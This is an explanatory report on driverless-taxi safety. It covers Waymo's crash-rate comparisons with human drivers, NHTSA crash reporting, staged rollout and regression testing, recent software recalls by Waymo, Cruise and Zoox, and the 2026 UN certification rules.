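The figure of 841 in Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) is the number of injury crashes avoided, not the number of injuries, as the headline says. One crash can injure several people.

The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and these made up nearly half of its injury crashes.

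*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), by a Waymo team, is the latest peer-reviewed version of this comparison. It covers 56.7 million miles and also found the largest reduction at intersections. An earlier Waymo paper found an 80% reduction in injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, so the estimate has barely changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

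### How Waymo calculates the human rate

Waymo calculates a human crash rate from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Because dense districts have more crashes, it weights the human rate in each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human crash rate to allow for the 32% that drivers never report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, because nobody has a good estimate of how many go unreported.

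The comparison also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the first figure would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers appear to crash about three-quarters more often.

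Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo still can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages. None of the cities in the comparison has much snow. Waymo also has too few freeway miles to compare freeway crash rates, though Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) have published human rates to use once it has enough.

The average human driver is also a low standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo's tests use a stricter standard, the always-attentive NIEON model, but there is no crash rate for it because nobody knows how many miles people drive that attentively. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo on insurance claims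 over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models, so Waymo's newer cars seem to explain little of the difference.

### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with unreported crashes differently, by reading descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that standard or might have met it.

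Waymo had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Its rate was 68% lower than human drivers' (95% interval 60–75%), and its injury-crash rate was 81% lower (68–89%). The overall result agrees well with Waymo's, but the two studies use very different human crash rates for some cities. The table compares Waymo's own injury-crash rate through June 2026 with both.

| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human rate used by Waymo | Human rate used by IIHS | Reduction with Waymo's human rate | Reduction with the IIHS human rate |
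|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% | 58% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% | 47% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% | 50% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 | 84% | 63% |

Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all of the difference between the human rates in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but little of it in San Francisco. IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's weighting is probably fairer for a taxi service, but the 90% depends heavily on it. The last column is the least favourable combination, because Waymo's rate includes injuries that people would not have reported and the human rate does not. Even in that column, Waymo's rate is about half the human rate or lower in every city.

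The IIHS results are less certain for individual types of crash. Waymo's vehicles were hit from behind at a rate 40% lower than human drivers' vehicles, but the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, and could be anything from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's longer record suggests that the true rate is lower.

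The Waymo cars also had fewer people in them to be hurt, since 31 of the 64 were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Empty cars can't explain the whole result, because airbag crashes, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo car, fell by as much as injury crashes.

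### The crash-reporting order

Apart from the insurance study, all these analyses of Waymo's crashes rely on reports that the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required since 2021. Its Standing General Order applies to crashes in which an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA introduced the order to find defects, not to compare crash rates.

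Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, such as when one car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. An amendment that took effect that month set a reporting minimum for property damage. Companies must still report the most serious crashes within five days, and can submit reports of other reportable crashes to NHTSA in monthly batches. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* lists deaths, hospital transport and airbag deployments among the events that require a report.

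IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the new threshold makes the reports easier to compare with police records. But outsiders can no longer see many of the minor contacts that might reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. They also can't treat a fall in reports after June 2025 as an improvement, since most of the earlier reports described crashes that a person would not have reported. The amendment also removed each crash's ZIP code, which researchers need to match crashes to local human rates, but NHTSA restored it in September 2025. Consumer Reports objected that the amendment did little about companies that fail to report crashes.

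In 2026 NHTSA asked to continue the reporting programme for three more years. Its notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), describes the request as a renewal of the streamlined version and invites comments until 25 June.

The order has never required companies to report mileage, and Waymo is the only large operator that publishes enough of it. IIHS found 50 crashes of Cruise vehicles and 10 of Zoox vehicles that people would probably or possibly have reported, but it could not calculate a crash rate for either company or for Tesla. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, writes that Tesla reported four more crashes in July, one of them classed as a remote-operator collision.

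Jang included every operator by comparing types of crash, which doesn't require mileage data. A language model sorted the descriptions of 2,450 crashes into the categories used for human crashes, and Jang compared those from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of the driverless cars' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. These results can't show whether an operator crashes more or less often than people do, because a company could have the same mix of crashes as Waymo but ten times as many per mile.

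Jang also documents features of the data that can mislead researchers. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for only "none" finds 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Companies tow their cars after minor damage, so a tow is a poor sign of a severe crash. The companies also write the crash descriptions themselves. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model, given only the descriptions, identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in just seven.

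IIHS wants NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage by location, to limit what they can redact, and to distinguish remote driving from remote advice. OMB, the White House budget office, lists a planned NHTSA rule that would include measures for tracking safety outcomes.

### What 271 million miles can settle

Waymo has driven enough miles to show that its cars have fewer injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes than average drivers on the streets where they operate, but not enough to show this for every outcome in every city. In Atlanta, the difference in injury and airbag crashes was statistically significant after 5.4 million miles. Serious-injury crashes are rarer, and human drivers would be expected to have only about two there in 8.6 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would also have none 15% of the time.

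It is not yet clear whether Waymo's fleet has fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. The fleet has driven almost 275 million miles, the distance it would have to cover without a death in the RAND calculation, but Waymo does not list fatal crashes separately and considers its mileage too low for a significant result. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so at that rate the fleet would have had about six. If it had none, the difference would be significant. But the three crashes in Waymo's most serious category may include fatal ones. If all three were fatal, the difference would not be significant, because a fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes 15% of the time.

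The total also combines many software releases. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics, and notes that recent driving makes up most of the total. The statistical argument was stronger when the fleet was small. The fleet had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and covered about 100 million more in the next six months, or 3.9 million a week. At the current rate, a release in use for six weeks would cover 23 million miles and have about 16 injury crashes.

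If Waymo investigated every release with 23 or more injury crashes, it would investigate an unchanged release 5% of the time and one with twice the injury-crash rate 95% of the time. It would investigate a release with a 50% higher rate only 57% of the time. Outsiders can't run this check because Waymo publishes its miles by city but not by release.

### From a crash to a permanent test

Fleet records can reveal gaps in a test suite. Waymo's 2022 collision avoidance criterion did not cover hits from behind, yet rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes. In the IIHS study, the Waymo car was usually the one struck. Software that brakes less abruptly could prevent some of these crashes, even though the other driver may be legally at fault.

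Suppose a driverless taxi travelling at 50 km/h brakes as hard as it can for a plastic bag, and a van 10 metres behind runs into it. Engineers can turn this crash into a test in four steps.

1. *Triage* decides which events deserve attention. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Engineers should also consider how bad the crash could have been, and search the logs for near misses of the same kind. If the fleet brakes hard for bags every day, the van was not just bad luck.
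2. *Reconstruction* recovers the positions and speeds of both vehicles from the taxi's sensor records. Engineers then run the same release in the reconstructed scene. If the simulated taxi doesn't brake for the bag, the reconstruction is missing whatever caused the mistake.
3. *Generalisation* turns the single event into a scenario with ranges, such as different bags, speeds and distances to the van. If the van's driver reacts like the competent driver in the UN regulation, the van needs a gap of 20 metres when the taxi brakes at 7.6 m/s², but only about 5 metres when it brakes at 3 m/s². A reasonable pass criterion is therefore that the taxi brakes no harder than 3 m/s² for a bag when a vehicle is close behind.
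4. *Regression testing* makes the scenario permanent. The old release should fail it and the repaired one should pass. Engineers also need an opposite test in which a child runs out from the same place, since the easiest way to pass the first test is to brake less for everything.

Once the repaired release is on the road, the rate of hard braking for harmless objects should fall. If it doesn't, the scenario probably didn't reproduce the real cause.

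### Shadow running

In *shadow running*, a company tries a new release in real traffic before letting it drive. The new software receives the sensor data and computes its decisions, but the old software controls the car. Comparing the two releases is fair at first, because both respond to the same situation.

Suppose the two releases run together for 4 million miles and disagree about whether to brake hard in 500 situations. Reviewers judge each case without knowing which release made which decision. If they prefer the old release in 150 cases and the new one in 350, the new one is probably better on average. The 150 cases still need investigation, like the new failures in a regression experiment. The company should decide beforehand how many miles to run, and stop early if the new release would clearly have hit someone the old one avoided.

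Shadow running compares the old and new software fairly only until their decisions differ. If the new software would have braked half a second later, the car still brakes when the old software triggers the brakes, and everything afterwards follows from that. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened under the new software, including how other people would have reacted. Shadow running therefore can't measure how often other vehicles would rear-end cars using the new release, because the drivers behind respond only to the braking that actually happens.

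The extra software also must not slow down the software in control. Running it on a separate computer avoids this, but then the test won't show whether the new release is too slow on the computer it will eventually use.

### Staged rollout

The next step is to run the new release on a few cars. In a week, 1% of a fleet the size of Waymo's will cover 39,000 miles. By the zero-failure formula, a week without an injury crash rules out only rates above about one in 13,000 miles, whereas Waymo's cars have one in about 1.5 million miles. This stage can reveal obvious faults, such as stopping at every green light, but not a modest rise in injuries.

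In later stages, the company can randomly assign half the cars in each city to the new release and half to the old one each morning, as in a medical trial. Weather, traffic and roadworks then affect both groups about equally. If the company gave the new release to its quietest city first, it could mistake the effect of easier streets for an improvement in the software.

The company also needs a stopping rule that allows for repeated checks. A team that tests for a difference five times at the usual 5% level has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. One way to avoid this is to update a single number after every crash. If both groups drive the same distance, and *a* injury crashes occur on the new release and *b* on the old, the number is

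(4/3)ᵃ × (2/3)ᵇ

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed crashes if the new release has twice the crash rate of the old, divided by their probability if the rates are equal. The company returns to the old release if the ratio rises above 20 and expands the rollout if it falls below 1/20. However often the team checks, the chance of withdrawing a release that is as safe as the old one is at most 5%, and so is the chance of expanding one with twice the crash rate. With 22 crashes on the new release and eight on the old, the ratio is 21.9, so the company returns to the old release.

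Even at Waymo's scale, the randomised comparison would take about 12 weeks on average to detect a doubling of injury crashes. The six-week alarm is faster because it compares the new release with a rate from years of driving, but a hard winter or a new city could also set it off. The randomised comparison would take about four days if it counted an event twenty times as common as injury crashes. Candidates include hard braking and minor contacts, which the company can still count even though it no longer has to report them all. Waymo would have to check that these events rise and fall with injuries, since a release could brake hard less often because it fails to notice hazards.

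Some events should stop a rollout regardless of the count. If a car running the new release hits a pedestrian whom the old release avoids in a reconstruction of the crash, the company has found a regression, and waiting for the count to reach 20 would expose more people to it.

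## Recalls that exposed gaps in testing

When a dangerous fault gets past a company's tests and its staged rollout, the company may have to recall the software. Under US law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA and repair it free of charge. Driverless taxi companies own their cars, so they can install new software themselves without waiting for customers to bring cars to a garage. In each of its four recalls in 2024 and 2025, Waymo had repaired every affected car before it filed the report.

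### What a recall report contains

Companies file a standard form, the Part 573 report, named after the federal regulation that requires it. It has fields for the number of vehicles, the faulty component, its production dates, the defect, the risk, the cause, a chronology and the remedy. For software, the production dates are usually the dates of the affected releases. A company that files without a final remedy must amend the report later, as NHTSA reminded Waymo after a recall in 2026.

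The recall form does not cover testing, and none of the reports from Cruise, Waymo and Zoox describes the tests the faulty software had passed. Companies also tend to leave the cause field empty. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) lists the cause as "not reported", although the defect description explains what the software did incorrectly.

Recall reports provide only clues about where a test suite failed, but NHTSA can demand much more information, which could show exactly where. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked Waymo for every test related to passing stopped school buses, the criteria it used, and every relevant design change since March 2020. A company that doesn't answer fully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

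| Gap in the suite | How the fault gets through | Clue in a recall report | Repair to the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing situation | No test contains it | The defect goes back to the oldest driverless software | Add the scenario, with ranges |
| Wrong pass criterion | A test contains the situation but accepts a dangerous response | The car detected the hazard but did too little | Tighten the criterion |
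| Missed regression | An update breaks something that worked, and no test reveals it | The defect begins with a particular release | Run a suitable test on every release |
| Narrow re-test | The repair works for the original event but not for similar ones | Similar events continue after the repair | Vary the event and its possible causes |

### Cruise and the second half of a collision

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the taxi braked hard and steered right but still struck the pedestrian. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and directed the taxi to pull over out of traffic, dragging the pedestrian forward.

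Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and simulating similar collisions. It estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It then stopped its driverless fleet and recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Cruise wrote that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was.

The affected software went back two years, so a recent update probably didn't introduce the fault. Cruise's tests may have omitted the situation or ended too early. In a collision avoidance test, the car has failed once it touches a pedestrian, so engineers have little reason to continue the run. To find this fault, they would have to keep the simulation going and require the car to stay still if someone might be underneath it.

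Test driving would have been a slow way to find the problem. Cruise would have needed 30 million miles without such a collision to rule out a rate above one per 10 million miles under the zero-failure formula. But a fleet that drives 3.9 million miles a week, as Waymo's now does, would have one such collision every three weeks to six months at Cruise's estimated rate.

### A towed truck, a utility pole and some gates

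In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car ran into it at low speed. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the risk to software that could wrongly predict how a vehicle towed in this way would move. Waymo updated all 444 affected cars by 12 January and filed the recall in February.

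Waymo called the situation "exceptionally rare", which suggests that its test suite didn't cover it, but the report doesn't confirm this. The second collision is a real example of identical cars making the same mistake.

In May 2024, a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once:

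- the pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge in front of it
- the perception software gave the pole a low "damage score"
- the pole was in the car's intended path
- nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away

A suite that covers every pair of conditions would include all four together only by chance. If each condition occurred independently in one test in ten, all four would coincide in one test in 10,000. Waymo corrected the software and the map on 672 vehicles within 16 days. Either correction could change how a car behaves near a pole, so engineers should run regression tests after a map update even when the software stays the same.

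NHTSA opened an investigation that same month into collisions with stationary objects, citing seven collisions with gates or chains since December 2022. Waymo later told the agency about nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that its safety process had already identified these collisions as an area for improvement and that updates were in progress. Better tests might not have changed much here, because Waymo knew about the problem and kept the cars in service while it worked on a repair.

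The repaired release had reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024, and Waymo recalled the earlier software on 1,212 vehicles in May 2025. Waymo wrote that the release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but did not claim that it eliminated them. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December 2024, during the rollout. The report doesn't identify the release on that car, so outsiders can't tell whether the repair had failed.

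### The stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about a Waymo car that didn't wait (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The car came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it.

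Waymo explained the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With this release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes decided that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. Waymo wrote that the feature predated the August release but this behaviour did not.

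By the company's own account, then, this was a regression, and engineers who tested only the new prediction method could easily have missed it.

The sequence of events comes from Waymo's report, Austin ISD's letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), and news reports by FOX 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*) and FOX Business (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*).

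| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo attributes to the fault |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the fault |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent repair outside its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | The repair reaches all affected cars in stages |
| 20 November | The Austin school district counts 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after 5 November |
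| 1 December | Another violation in Austin |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 11 December – 12 January 2026 | Four more violations in Austin |

A school-bus test could have missed this regression if it ended when the car stopped, because many of the cars stopped or slowed down correctly and then drove on. The Austin district's transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treated a bus like a stop sign. In the violation of 1 December, the bus had been standing with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. A better test would run for several minutes, put a second bus behind the car so that the car seems to be in the way, and require the car to stay still until the stop arm folds back and the lights go off.

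Some of the cars involved in the five violations between 5 and 20 November may still have been running the old software, so the violations don't prove that the repair failed. In one of the five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district took the violations as proof that the repair had failed, and demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed the repair was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

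The violations in December and January are harder to dismiss, because by then every affected car had the repair. The district's rate fell from 1.5 violations a week before 20 November to about 0.6 a week over the next eight weeks. But schools were closed for part of that time, and five violations are too few to establish a trend.

At least one of these violations had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the event of 12 January from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also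 passed the bus.

The November repair changed how the car weighs blocking a vehicle against waiting for a bus, but it would not correct a wrong answer from a remote assistant, so the test suite has to include the assistant. In some runs the assistant should give the wrong answer, and the car should pass only if it stays stopped while its own sensors detect the stop arm.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) describes further tests that Waymo ran with Austin's buses in December. Waymo told The Independent that it had collected data on the buses' light patterns with the district and had seen "material improvement". Confirming a repair like this takes many encounters. If Waymo's cars meet 500 stopped buses a week in Austin, 1.5 violations a week is one in every 333 encounters. Engineers would then need about 1,000 encounters without a violation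 to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen at all. A few days of tests with parked buses would not provide that many, though simulation could.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the repair. The repair could still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer. For example, three incidents a week in the nine weeks before the repair and one a week in the 35 school weeks after it would put 56% of the incidents after the repair, even though the rate had fallen by two-thirds. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according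 to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but not every violation leads to a citation, and the first event in Waymo's chronology did not lead to one.

The August release may not explain all the violations before the repair either. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of them happened before the August release, Waymo's cars already had another fault in how they handled school buses.

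The case therefore shows a regression, and probably an inadequate re-test as well. Waymo validated the repair before deploying it, yet cars with the repair kept passing stopped buses. It isn't public whether the original fault remained or the later violations had causes that the re-test didn't cover, such as the assistant's mistake.

### Floods, closed freeway lanes and smoke

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but drove on at a lower speed. The error was in its response, and it would still have passed a test that only required it to slow down for water. The report doesn't say whether Waymo had such a test.

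That day Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It recalled 3,791 vehicles in May, while it was still developing a permanent repair. Until the repair is ready, engineers need to test the restriction, for example by checking that the system sends no cars down a flood-prone road when heavy rain is forecast.

Also in April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction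 zone, or both.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June. The recall covers software dating back to March 2022, so nothing in the report suggests a regression. However, the April measures may reflect a narrow re-test, since they followed failures at closed ramps and the next failures involved cones between lanes.

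The June repair may have been too narrow as well. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, California barred Waymo from its freeways after three more of the company's cars entered construction zones, and Waymo then filed two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries. The page gives 3,871 vehicles for these recalls, the same number as in June, which may be a mistake.

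On 20 June, an empty Zoox taxi drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not marked with cones. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed out with guidance from a remote operator. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers all 105 of its driverless taxis. Zoox found no similar event in its records, directed its cars away from active fires, and released new software on 15 July. It described the update as an improvement to existing smoke detection, so its tests may have included some smoke, but not smoke this thick or a fire scene without cones. A week before the recall, the top US road-safety official had complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

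### A test family for closed freeway lanes

If engineers turned the Bay Area events into a single test, with the same cones at the same distances, they would risk another narrow re-test. A small family of tests can cover the known ways a vehicle might enter a construction zone.

| Test | What to vary | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Closed ramp | Sign alone or sign with cones; day, night or rain; closure on the map or not | The car stays off the ramp and finds another route |
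| Lane closed with cones | Cones 10 to 30 m apart; one missing or knocked over; straight road or bend | No wheel crosses the line of cones |
| Cones beside the lane and a hazard ahead | Stopped lorry, slow car or debris, 60 to 200 m away | The car avoids the hazard without crossing the cones, if the reference driver could |
| Car already in the closed lane | Empty lane, workers on foot, or a reversing works lorry | The car slows to 30 km/h or less, asks for remote help, and stops before it reaches anyone |
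| Police directing traffic | Hand signals, or a patrol car holding back the traffic | The car follows the signals and stays behind the patrol car |

The test with a hazard ahead matters most, because Waymo named a conflict between hazards and construction zones as a possible cause. A car at 105 km/h needs about 98 metres to stop for a stationary lorry if it reacts and brakes like the competent driver in the UN regulation. If the lorry is further away than that, the car can stop in time and should not cross the cones. If it is closer, an empty closed lane may be the safest place to go, but not one with workers in it. For those cases, engineers should compare the likely injuries from each option rather than fail every run that crosses the cones.

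This test covers three hazards, eight distances, and three kinds of light, with the line of cones intact or broken and the closure on or off the map, for a total of 288 combinations. Simulating each combination ten times would take 2,880 runs. The recalled release should fail some of these runs, as with any test built from a real event.

A car can pass nearly all these tests by slowing down or changing lanes whenever it detects anything orange. Over-caution is dangerous on a freeway, and can lead to a recall of its own. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* concerned unexpected braking that could cause a vehicle following closely to hit the car from behind. After the repair, engineers should therefore re-run ordinary freeway tests, including:

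- a stray cone on the shoulder, or a lorry carrying cones
- construction signs that workers left up after finishing
- roadworks behind a barrier on the other side of the freeway
- a marked diversion that takes all traffic between two rows of cones
- debris in the car's lane when the next lane is open
- normal merging, lane changes and exits

To pass, the car should keep within 10 km/h of the surrounding traffic and brake no harder than 3 m/s², unless a real hazard requires otherwise. The diversion is the most useful of these tests because the car has to drive between cones, which it must not do at a closed lane. The debris test checks whether added caution around construction zones has made the software worse at handling other hazards. Engineers should run the old release on the same tests for comparison.

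### What recall reports leave out

In all eight recalls, events on the road revealed the fault or showed that it was still there. Recall reports leave out faults that engineers caught before release, so nobody can calculate a test suite's success rate from recalls alone.

The companies also write the reports themselves and decide how to describe the defect. Cruise's recall covered only what its cars did after a collision, while NHTSA was also examining reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks. In the school-bus recall, Waymo counted 12 citations, although the Austin district alone had counted 19 violations by then. Both numbers may be right, since Waymo counted only citations that it attributed to the August release.

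The number of vehicles in a recall mostly reflects the size of the fleet. Waymo's recalls grew from 444 vehicles to 3,871 because it had more cars, and each report lists the defect as present in 100% of the recalled vehicles. The number of recalls is not a good measure of safety either, because a company that files readily will look worse than one that waits. Zoox filed a recall after a single event without injuries, whereas Waymo filed its recall for gates and chains after 16 collisions.

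Press counts of recalls can be unreliable. WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026) called the June recall Waymo's fourth in 28 months, but NHTSA's files contain six for that period. Anyone comparing companies should count NHTSA's reports directly and check for amended versions to avoid counting a recall twice.

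## Certification rules for first approval and later changes

In November 2025, Waymo installed new software to fix how its cars respond to school buses, without needing a federal agency's approval. In the European Union, an authority must approve a driverless vehicle type before anyone sells it, and some later software changes need approval too. Under both systems, someone must decide what evidence is good enough and how much of it a company must produce again after a change.

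### Fixed tests and safety cases

A regulator can publish tests with pass marks. For example, it might require a delivery robot to stop within half a metre from full speed on wet paving. Any laboratory can run this test, and buyers can compare one robot with another. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) give two ways to make regulation concrete. One is to use metrics and checklists of this kind, and the other is to define "safety" and "risk" precisely, so that a company knows what it has to prove.

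A company that has to prove safety in general usually writes a safety case. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) says a safety case should contain a description of the vehicles and their operation, a safety analysis, test results, evidence about how the company manages safety, and an argument that all this is enough. The report proposes that the manufacturer write one for the vehicle and the operator write another for the service.

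Part of a safety case for the delivery robot might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most one street crossing in 80,000 is unsafe |
| Argument | A vehicle is dangerously close at no more than one crossing in ten, and the robot misjudges at most one such encounter in 8,000 |
| Evidence on exposure | Logs of 50,000 crossings in the town |
| Evidence on misjudgements | 24,000 simulated encounters without a failure, and track tests that validate the simulator |

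If the company moves to a town where a vehicle is dangerously close at one crossing in five, the test results remain valid but no longer support the claim. A list of passed tests would not reveal this. The argument could, but only if someone reads it closely enough to notice that the logs came from another town.

Many rules combine the two approaches. For example, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, in the copy that MarkLines publishes, contains technical requirements, tests, audits and reporting duties.

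### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two parallel texts because countries certify vehicles differently. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use *type approval*, in which an authority certifies a vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members, including the United States, decide how to put the regulation into national law.

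Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the member states six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The new rules require a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). The rules set no maximum crash rate. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

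To be certified, a company must first have a *safety management system*, a set of procedures for controlling risk from development until the last vehicle leaves service. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that both internal and external auditors must examine this system periodically. An auditor might pick ten near misses from the company's logs and check whether each led to a new test.

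The tests must be credible, and companies must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a June 2026 amendment that requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. A company whose simulator renders shadows too softly would have to document that limitation and find other evidence that its cars can drive in low sun.

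The company must then submit a safety case that an independent reviewer has examined. The authority assesses it and may run confirmatory tests, although GTR 26 leaves that choice to each country. The performance requirements are broad. For example, the system's driving must not cause a collision, and the system must reduce the severity of collisions it can't avoid.

Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must notify authorities quickly of critical events, send short-term reports on other significant ones, and report trends periodically. The vehicles must also record data that investigators can retrieve.

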